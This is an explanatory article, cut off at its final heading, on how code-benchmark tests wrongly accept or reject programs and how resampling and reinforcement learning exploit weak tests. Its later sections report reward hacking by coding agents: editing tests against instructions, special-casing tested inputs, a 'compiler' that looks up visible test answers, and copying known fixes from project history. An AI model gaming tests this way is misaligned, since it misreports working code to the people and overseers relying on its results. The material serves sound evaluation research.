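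A patch can behave differently and still be correct. The team inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify the intended behaviour, and perhaps only the project's maintainers could have told them. From this sample and the full test runs, they estimated that 11.0% of accepted patches were wrong, counting all the undecided patches as correct. Counting them all as wrong would raise the estimate to about 31%.

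In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more thoroughly for faults in more recent patches. They collected 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025 and used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages.

The first stage is meant to test code that the original tests never run. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, then revises any that depend on incidental details, such as the wording of an error message. An analysis tool finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests don't run all of these lines, GPT-5 writes more tests.

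In the second, adversarial stage, GPT-5 alters the gold patch to produce a wrong patch that still passes the original tests. A majority vote of three model judgements screens out alterations that are irrelevant to the issue and identifies those that don't change the program's behaviour. If a wrong patch also passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test that the gold patch passes and the wrong patch fails.

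One task, for example, concerned software that reads astronomical data files, in which the word "NO" marks a missing value. The software was supposed to accept the word in any mix of upper and lower case. GPT-5 wrote a patch that recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the patch passed because the original tests used only the first two spellings. A test with "No" catches this patch and any other patch with the same gap.

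The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Some of the rejections may be mistakes, since Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 tasks were too strict and corrected them. Excluding the rejections on those tasks leaves 1,683, or 15.2% of all the patches.

Even some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches passed a database password to another program without converting it to text. They failed because the new tests included a whole-number password, while the original tests used only text. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, asked only for a new way of passing the password. Whether a password may be a number is the kind of question Wang and colleagues left undecided.

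The number of rejections also depends on the method. UTBoost, an earlier tool for generating tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a third tool, PROBE, on the same benchmark. PROBE lowered the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%, whereas SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 14.6 percentage points. PROBE is more cautious in that it rewrites the gold patch in equivalent forms, for instance with different variable names, and discards any new test that one of these versions fails.

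Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. SWE-bench Pro is a more difficult benchmark, on which the best agent scored 45.9%. SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 of its tasks. The sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the drop is somewhat larger than it would be for the whole benchmark.

### Programs from coding contests

Tests should work better in programming contests, because organisers write hidden tests specifically to catch wrong solutions and the problem statements specify exactly which inputs are allowed. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (August 2026), Xie, Xie and colleagues checked the official tests of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, using 20,375 accepted human-written programs for 106 problems.

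A coding agent received each problem's statement and one correct solution, and wrote test inputs intended to break wrong programs. It did not see the official tests or the programs under audit. The researchers counted a program as wrong only if it failed one of the agent's tests and the test's input passed a validator, a program written from the problem statement alone that rejects forbidden inputs. They took the expected output from eight accepted solutions and used slow but simple brute-force programs to resolve disagreements.

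OpenAI's Codex agent produced 729 reproducible failures. The researchers withdrew 125, nearly all of them on one problem, because a larger panel of accepted programs gave different outputs from the original eight. They removed another 15 that came from rounding differences. This left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of the sample, across 74 of the 106 problems.

Four other agents did the same work, and the five together found 906 wrong programs, or 4.4%. No agent found more than 597, so each missed at least a third of these, and all five probably missed others. Xie and colleagues call the count of 589 a lower bound for their sample and do not extend it to the rest of AtCoder. They also discarded 1,094 programs that had failed only on forbidden inputs. Without the validator, the number of programs reported as wrong would have more than doubled.

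The official tests were still slightly better than those of any single agent. On programs that AtCoder had rejected, each agent's tests had a fault detection rate at most 1.7 percentage points below that of the official tests. The rate for the same number of random inputs was 10.9 points below that of the official tests.

It is tempting to set AtCoder's 2.9% beside the 19.8% from SWE-ABS and conclude that agents are less reliable than people, or that contest tests are seven times better. The two rates do not support either conclusion, because almost everything differs between the studies:

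- **Tasks:** A contest problem is small and exactly specified, whereas a SWE-bench task changes a large project on the basis of an issue that may leave much unsaid.
- **Candidates:** People wrote the AtCoder programs, and agents wrote the SWE-bench patches.
- **Labels:** Xie and colleagues relied on agreement between several independent solutions. Yu and colleagues had one gold patch per task, and the model that wrote their tests had seen it.

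Separating these causes would take a study in which people and agents attempt the same tasks and face the same checks.

### What the missed faults have in common

Yu and colleagues inspected 100 of the patches that only their strengthened tests rejected. They classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. Another 7 mixed up data types, 6 mishandled boundary cases such as empty inputs, 1 was off by one in a count or position, and 4 had other faults.

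One logic error involved the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages, which copies a record. Django showed the button to users with permission to change records, when it should have required permission to add them. The agent's patch required both permissions. It passed because the original tests included no user who could add and view records but not change them.

Li and colleagues describe an incomplete fix to the way Django escapes special characters in text. Another function has to reverse this escaping before it processes web addresses, so the gold patch changed both functions. An agent changed only the escaping function and still passed, because the developers' test checked only the escaped text.

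Both patches handle the main case in the issue but fail on a related one. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in half of their 22 certainly wrong patches, which did what the issue asked but broke something else.

To find gaps in the tests, Li and colleagues altered the gold patches. In 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least one altered version still passed the original tests. This means the tests might accept a wrong patch in 77% of tasks, not that agents submit wrong patches that often. PROBE produced a validated test that separates the altered versions from the gold patch for only 211 tasks, so some of the altered versions may be harmless.

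The team then inspected 77 of the affected tasks. In 43, the tests tried too few inputs. For example, one fix had to forward several security settings for a database connection, but the test used only one configuration. In 15 tasks the tests did not run all of the changed code, in 6 they did not reproduce the necessary environment, and in the remaining 13 their assertions were too weak.

### Why line coverage does not reveal them

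Programmers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. A stricter measure, branch coverage, also tracks whether each condition has come out both true and false. Low coverage is a useful warning, because a test cannot find a fault in code it never runs. Measuring coverage could have exposed the gap in the 15 tasks where the tests never ran part of the changed code.

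High coverage is much weaker evidence. To reveal a fault, a test must run the faulty line with an input that makes it misbehave. The error must then affect something the test checks, and the assertion must be strict enough to fail. Coverage measures only whether the line ran. A test that checks only that a function returns a number gets the same coverage as one that checks the number's value. Any single test covers all three lines of ChatGPT's faulty answer to problem 58. An incomplete patch can also have full coverage, because coverage doesn't count missing code.

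Liu and colleagues produced some evidence of the difference when they tried to shrink their enlarged test suite. They kept the original HumanEval tests and added as few of the new ones as possible, using three criteria in turn. One selection had to match the full suite's branch coverage. Another had to detect the same small faults planted in the reference solutions, as in mutation testing. The last had to reject the same wrong programs from other models. The scores, in per cent, were as follows:

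| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4 | 73.2 | 34.1 |
| Selected for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0 | 71.3 | 32.9 |
| Selected for planted faults | 11.4 | 82.9 | 69.5 | 32.9 |
| Selected for other models' wrong programs | about 14 | 78.7 | 65.2 | 29.3 |
| Full suite | 764.1 | 76.2 | 63.4 | 29.3 |

The tests selected for coverage reached every branch that the full suite reached, but they accounted for only a fifth of the fall in GPT-4's score. Selecting tests that caught planted faults worked better for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, though not for StarCoder, a weaker model. Selecting tests that caught other models' wrong programs worked best, probably because different models make similar mistakes, but this method requires programs already known to be wrong.

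SWE-ABS shows the same difference on whole projects. GPT-5's initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for unrun lines raised this only to 198, while adding tests aimed at deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. The search for unrun lines looked only within the function or class that the gold patch had changed, so a wider search might have found more.

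Mutation testing is limited by which faults the tester plants. Li and colleagues altered the gold patches both with fixed rules, such as replacing "and" with "or", and with a language model. The rule-based changes passed the original tests in 50 tasks, and the model's changes passed in 380. The comparison favours the model, which was given the tests and told to get past them. Even so, a suite that catches every rule-based fault may accept the more plausible mistakes that a model can make.

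## How often do tests reject correct code?

Tests that reject correct code are usually overspecified, meaning they require a detail that the specification leaves open. SWE-bench's tests are prone to this because developers wrote them to confirm their own fixes.

The tests for the SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551 can reject correct code. According to the issue, pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program, ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, which doesn't appear in the issue. An agent may put the same logic in a function with another name or in existing functions. Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in that file, and the benchmark records a failure.

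In another task, django-16667, the test checks for a return value that the issue doesn't specify. A date field on a web form crashed when someone submitted an extremely large year, month or day, and the only stated requirement is that it should not crash. The test requires the field to return exactly the string "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that the field already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates. A fix that does the same here stops the crash but fails the test.

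A test may fairly require some things that the issue does not state. If a project's existing code always raises a certain error for bad input, a competent developer would use that error too. Separating fair inferences from arbitrary choices takes judgement, which makes false rejections harder to measure than false acceptances. One input with a wrong output shows that an accepted program is wrong. But when a program fails a test, the results look the same whether the program is correct or not, so someone has to compare the program with a loosely worded issue.

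### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI had already screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for tests like these. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review, of the 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked the problems they reported.

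The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of the implementation, as in pylint-4551. In 18.8%, they checked functionality that the description did not mention. For example, one pull request to SymPy, an algebra package, fixed three bugs. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

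Wu and colleagues caution that a sample of tasks chosen because a model failed them cannot give a rate for the whole benchmark. The audit does show that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed.

Tests that reject correct code can be much more common among tasks that models fail. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents. Two models rated every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. If either model suspected that an assertion was too strict, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue, and the researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected one of these fixes. They found such errors in 55% of 2,001 tasks. In a subset of 512 tasks, the share was 74% among those that a small model had failed in all eight attempts and 20% among those it had sometimes solved.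 Models also judged whether the alternative fixes were reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect assertions without seeing the models' verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that the issue left the tested detail open.

In February, OpenAI advised other developers to report results on SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken, based on their instructions, tests and model attempts. Two separate reviews followed. In one, agents ran tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before reading the filter's analysis.

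The review with agents found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises this as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the totals exclude any broken tasks among them.

The defects were mainly of four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the prompt does not specify.
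- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes can pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

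### How a model can pass 80% of the tasks when 30% are broken

The best pass rate on these 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 73% using the count of broken tasks from the review with agents, or 66% using the engineers' count.

A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. The review with agents left 531 tasks that it did not judge broken, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken ones.

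Low-coverage tests make a task easier, which explains some of these passes. But only about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, had low coverage as the engineers' most common label. Even if a model passed all of those, at least 36 passes would have to come from tasks with a different main defect.

A strict test rejects a correct fix only if it differs from the original in the detail the test checks. A model can pass if it happens to choose the same name or wording, perhaps because the existing code suggests it, or if it finds the original fix. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

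### Finding overspecified tests with language models

Expert reviews like these are expensive. Aggarwal and Hu studied whether language models could find overspecified tests using only the task description and the tests. Their two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were told to imagine several competent developers, each writing a correct fix, who know the project and have read the description but not the tests or the original fix. The judges then decided whether all of these fixes would pass.

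The two judges score each task on a scale from 1 to 4. A score of 1 means that the tests check what the description states. A score of 2 means that they also check what a careful reader would infer, but nothing more. At 3, the tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as the exact wording of a message. At 4, they depend on how the developer wrote the fix, for instance by calling a function that the description never mentions. A task counts as overspecified if both judges give it at least a 3.

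The researchers tested the final prompt on 206 held-out tasks. The judges flagged 100 of the 112 tasks (89%) that earlier human audits had identified as overspecified. They also flagged 4 of the 94 tasks (4%) that human annotators had considered fair and nearly all leading agents had solved. These were clear cases, so the judges may do worse on borderline ones. None of the 94 fair tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro, so the rate of false flags on that benchmark is unknown.

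Across the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro, even though SWE-Bench Pro adds lists of requirements to its issues. On average, 31% of the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved a flagged task, while 88% solved an unflagged one. The flagged tasks may just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also tested the flags by running code.

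They collected 2,186 patches from those submissions. Each patch had failed the tests for the requested change on a flagged task but had not broken any regression tests. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the requirements it considered open, for example by replacing an exact error message with a check on the type of error. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass with the gold patch, and patches that had solved the original task still had to solve it. With these tests, 1,331 of the failed patches (61%) passed.

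Loosening a fair test also lets more patches through, so the 61% figure can't be read as the share of failed patches that were correct. As a control, the researchers made the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the 417 failed patches on those tasks then passed. When the model was free to decline, it left the tests for all 79 tasks unchanged.

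Most of the control patches that passed came from five tasks. In four of these, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way.

In the task pylint-4661, for example, the issue specifies one folder for pylint's data, but the original test requires another, and all 30 submissions failed. All 30 passed a loosened version of the test, including one that used the folder specified in the issue. But the loosened test would also accept an unsuitable location such as `/tmp/pylint`.

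The difference between 61% and 29% has a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 50 percentage points, so the flags do seem to identify tests that reject correct code. However, the difference is not the share of correct patches, because the model was loosening different kinds of requirements in the two groups. If every patch that passed were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 solved tasks, and Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper bounds.

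### Why METR found only one wrong rejection in 27

A small check by the research organisation METR seems to contradict these findings. As part of a study of whether project maintainers would accept agents' patches, METR (2026) had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%).

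OpenAI looked for flawed tasks among those that a model often failed, whereas METR looked for failed patches that should have passed. A flawed test causes a false rejection only if an agent writes an otherwise correct patch that differs from the gold patch in a detail that the test checks, and many patches for flawed tasks are incorrect anyway.

Maintainers can also reject a working patch for reasons such as style. In this study, they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. Some of the patches they rejected may therefore have worked.

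The sample was also small and covered only three projects. METR took the patches from a pilot and a later check rather than choosing them at random. Even in a random sample, one wrong rejection in 27 would be consistent with a true rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence.

### When the model has seen the answer

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or solutions were in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench, whose tasks come from popular open-source projects. In its February audit, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to elicit details of the task from another model. For the most serious cases, a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model being tested.

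GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the gold patch or exact details from the task description for some tasks. For example, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the description and corrected code for a Django task about usernames when given only the task's identifier. These are selected examples, and OpenAI did not report the share of tasks for which each model reproduced such material.

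Memory is especially useful when tests are overspecified, because it can supply details missing from the issue. The tests for django-14725 require an `edit_only` parameter, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

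A pass on an overspecified task doesn't prove contamination, since a model can sometimes infer the missing detail from the project's code. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for these details with and without access to the project. If a model can give a detail only when it sees the code, it is more likely to have inferred it.

New tasks remove the contamination but do not guarantee good tests, so Wu and colleagues recommend checking for contamination and faulty tests separately. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark that laboratories now report, is designed to avoid both. According to Epoch AI, its creators never submitted their solutions to the projects concerned, and its tests check observable behaviour instead of a specific implementation.

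### What both kinds of error do to a score

Suppose that a share s of a model's programs are correct. Let β be the false-rejection rate, the share of correct programs that fail the tests, and α the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that pass. The correct programs contribute s(1 − β) to the score, and the wrong ones, which make up 1 − s of the total, contribute (1 − s)α. Therefore

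measured score = s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α

If s = 0.70, α = 0.10 and β = 0.20, the measured score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.59, which is 11 points below the true score of 0.70.

The same tests can overstate a weaker model's score. If only 20% of its programs are correct, the measured score is 0.24, with 0.16 from correct programs that pass and 0.08 from wrong ones that pass, because the tests have many more wrong programs to accept. The tests also understate differences between models. The score changes by 1 − α − β, here 0.7, for every unit change in s, so a true improvement of ten points appears as seven, and a perfect model would score only 80%.

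These calculations use the same α and β for every model, but contamination can lower β for one model and not for another. Suppose a second model also writes correct programs 70% of the time but has memorized enough unstated details to reduce its β to 0.05. It would score 0.665 + 0.03, or about 0.70, more than ten points above the first model, even though its programs are correct no more often.

Audits often report the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which differs from α, the share of wrong patches that are accepted. In the first example, wrong programs make up 0.03 of the 0.59 that pass, or 5%, while α is 10%. The gap can be much larger for a strong agent. The stricter tests in SWE-ABS lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. If all those rejections were right, wrong patches accounted for 16.6 of the 78.8 points, or 21%. Dividing the 16.6 points by the share of all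 the agent's patches that were wrong gives α. If the original tests had rejected no correct patches, that share would be 37.8%, and α would be 44%.

The 61% that Aggarwal and Hu report is a share of the failed patches on flagged tasks, so it is not β either. One of the two top submissions in their study solved 396 tasks with the original tests and 41 more with the loosened ones. If all 437 patches were correct and the original tests had rejected no other correct ones, β for that submission would be 9%.

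Some published rates are hard to use in the formula because it is unclear what they are percentages of. VentureBeat reported an audit by Datacurve in which a language model judged agents' patches for 30 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. SWE-Bench Pro's tests reportedly rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. If these percentages are shares of all the patches, rather than of the correct and wrong patches separately, then α and β are higher. Datacurve also had an interest in the result because it created DeepSWE.

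### The trade-off between weak and strict tests

If the patches stay the same and the tests give consistent results, adding tests to a suite can only shrink the set of patches that pass it, as Wu and colleagues point out. This can reduce false acceptances but also increase false rejections. Removing or loosening tests has the opposite effect.

The benchmark *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how often tests written by coding agents accept wrong patches and reject correct ones, using the official tests of existing benchmarks to decide which patches count as correct. Of the 12 agent configurations it compares, the one that caught the most wrong patches rejected 88.57% of them but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. At these error rates, a model that was right 70% of the time would score about 39%.

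Another remedy is to add the missing requirement to the description instead of changing the test. Zhang and colleagues did this for some of the flawed SWE-Gym tasks, and the small model then passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task. In one task, adding a sentence raised the model's passes from zero to seven. However, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs met the researchers' conditions, which included not revealing the solution. A more explicit description also changes what the benchmark measures, since agents no longer have to work from the original issue.

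Benchmark designers can also reject tasks with overly specific tests from the start. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark for finding and fixing bugs, screens for tests that a reasonable fix would fail. Four people then reviewed a sample of 50 bugs. All four approved the tests for 47 bugs, and three of the four approved the tests for each of the remaining 3.

Strengthening existing tests without making them too strict is harder. In SWE-ABS, the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were still tied to the gold patch until Yu and colleagues revised or removed them by hand. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it is a share of tasks rather than of correct patches, so it is not β. To measure β, they would have needed a set of patches known to be correct that differed from the gold patch.

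## What happens when code is selected or trained to pass the tests?

Tests often help to produce a program as well as judge it. A user may sample programs from a model until one passes, or a laboratory may train the model to pass. A pass is then weaker evidence that the program is correct, because both methods favor any program that passes, even if it is wrong.

### Sampling until a program passes

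Suppose that each sample for a task is correct with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability q. If the samples are independent and the tests reject no correct programs, each sample passes with probability p + q. The chance that at least one of N samples passes is

1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ

This approaches 1 as N grows. But the failed samples reveal nothing about the one that passed, so the chance that it is correct is always

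p / (p + q)

Suppose each sample from a model has probability p of being correct and probability q of being wrong but still passing the tests. With p = q = 0.05, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 samples passes, but only a 50% chance that a passing program is correct. A stronger model might have p = 0.90 and q = 0.02, so that a single sample passes 92% of the time and 98% of passing programs are correct. The weaker model's pass@50 is higher than the stronger model's pass@1, yet a user of the weaker model will get a correct program at most half the time, however many samples they draw.

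Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used this argument against the hope that weak models could match strong ones by making enough attempts. They selected programs using HumanEval's original tests, then checked them with the much larger HumanEval+ suite. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Many of the models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

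The ratio p/(p + q) is constant for each task but differs between tasks. Easy tasks yield a passing program early, so the programs that pass only after many attempts come mostly from hard tasks, where p is low. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. They assume that 58% of tasks are easy, that Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on those and 13% of the time on the rest, and that the tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs. With one attempt per task, Llama delivers a correct program for 56% of tasks and a wrong one for 11%. With unlimited attempts, the shares rise to 72% and 28%, so the extra attempts add slightly more wrong programs than correct ones.

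Even if computation is free, whether another attempt is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If that harm equals the benefit of a correct program, then by the figures above it is best to stop after two attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm at four times the benefit in their HumanEval experiments, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the harm was high enough, it was best not to use the weaker models at all.

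Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved that when the user picks at random among the programs that passed, the chance of getting a correct one is the product of the two expressions above. He also reports, in apparent contradiction to Stroebl and colleagues, that the share of wrong programs that pass HumanEval's tests rises with a model's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

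Iyengar's α is the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to detect. If a weak model is right 5% of the time and has an α of 1.5%, 22% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and has an α of 31%, only 5% of its accepted programs are wrong. An α measured on one model's programs is therefore a poor estimate of another model's α.

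*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit of one test suite that found 28 defects, of which 24 caused false rejections and 2 caused false acceptances. It notes that false rejections deny a model credit for correct code, while false acceptances can limit what resampling achieves. By Iyengar's formula, false rejections also lower that limit unless q is zero. If the tests in the first example rejected half of the correct programs, the chance that an accepted program is correct would fall from a half to a third.

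### The same problem in automatic repair

Researchers had encountered this problem a decade earlier with tools that searched for patches without a language model. The best known, GenProg, altered faulty C programs at random and favoured the variants that passed more tests. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches gave the right outputs even on the tests GenProg had used. Some of the scripts that ran the tests had checked only whether the program exited without signalling an error. In the end, GenProg had produced a correct patch for just 2 of the 105 defects. (By Qi and colleagues' count, 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes in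 functionality, so there was no bug to fix.)

Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. If a feature crashes and few tests exercise it, removing the feature is an easy way to pass. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to demonstrate this. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. They then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly. This time GenProg produced no patches, so a user could see that it had failed.

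Smith and colleagues studied the same problem in 2015, using one set of tests to guide repairs and an independent set to judge them. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the results, patches often overfitted, passing the guiding tests but failing the independent ones. Better guiding tests improved results on the independent tests, but trimming patches to the smallest change that still passed did not eliminate overfitting.

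In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted the candidate patches available to two later tools, SPR and Prophet. For most of the programs they studied, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by hundreds or up to a thousand to one. For the PHP interpreter, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other program, the ratio was tens to one.

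When Long and Rinard let the tools make more kinds of change, the candidates included correct patches for more defects, but the tools often found fewer correct patches. They had more candidates to test in the time allowed, and more wrong patches could pass before they reached a correct one. Information from outside the tests helped. Prophet had learned from past human patches which changes tend to be right, and it tried those first. Its first passing patch was correct for 15 of the 19 defects that had a correct patch among the candidates, compared with 11 for SPR, which used hand-written rules.

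### Training on test results

Sampling leaves p and q unchanged, but training can change both. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. A model writes a program, the training system runs it on tests the model cannot see, and the program earns a reward if it passes. In GRPO, the version they use, the model writes several programs for each problem. Training then adjusts its weights to make the programs with above-average rewards more likely.

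A wrong program that passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one. Suppose again that p = q = 0.05 on some problem, and that training shifts probability from failing programs to passing ones in proportion to how common each already is. Both p and q rise until they reach 0.5. The pass rate rises from 10% to 100%, and the model becomes ten times as likely to write a wrong program that passes.

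Actual training does not necessarily keep p and q in proportion. Good programming habits help with many problems, which favours p, but a shortcut that exploits a common weakness in the tests can also earn rewards on many problems. On the hardest problems, where the model almost never finds a correct solution, wrong programs may earn nearly all of the reward. Gu and colleagues' model learned during one training run to write very short programs that exploited its tests, which shows that q can come to dominate.

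Training a model to imitate programs that passed the tests carries a similar risk. Stroebl and colleagues point out that some of these programs are wrong but labelled as correct, and they suspect that weak models combined with weak tests cannot produce good enough training data.

Reinforcement learning does not always lead to frequent test gaming (passing a check without doing what the specification asks). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks with tools to use and recorded how often they exploited the evaluation. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. These models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which part of their training caused the difference in rates.

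### Measuring test gaming

Test gaming is hard to count because a gamed pass and an honest one produce the same result. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering tests to contradict the task description, so that any pass violates the specification. Its tasks come from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. One version changes a single expected value, and another adds an assertion that conflicts with an existing one. The instructions tell the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong.

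With one expected value changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. Some models mostly edited the tests despite the instruction, while others more often wrote code that treated the tested cases specially. These rates measure how often a model passes when it has no honest way to do so, so they don't estimate q on ordinary tasks, where a correct solution would also pass.

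Newer models still do this, though less often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports a rate of 37.5% for that model on the company's own impossible coding tasks, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that can be solved honestly. The agent builds one of 30 systems, from a small parser for data files to an operating-system kernel, and can run a visible set of tests as it works. Held-out tests then check the result. For a database, the visible tests might check table joins and row grouping separately, while a held-out test combines them in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference solution passes both sets of tests.

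Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests. With Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on held-out tests than on visible ones. The gap's 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference solution's length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more rounds to improve their code did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

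The difference is better evidence of how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the code than of how often agents game them, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling all of it a "reward hacking gap". One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But an agent can also fail without gaming the tests, for example by building a database whose parts don't work together, and combined features may be harder to get right.

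### Copied solutions

An agent can also pass by finding the developers' fix on the public web or in the project's version history. Unlike contamination, this happens while the agent is working on the task.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain studied 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. A model read the record of each run, without knowing whether the agent had passed, and judged that the agent had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful runs. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

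The 63% overstates how much Opus 4.8 depended on copying. Retrieved fixes account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, but its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks on its own. Some of the drop may also come from losing useful documentation, which the restrictions block along with the answers. Jain treats this drop only as a proxy for the effect of leaked solutions.

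Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because of copied solutions, and the ranking changed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The new tasks also differ in other ways, so copying may not explain the whole change.

### What reduces the problem

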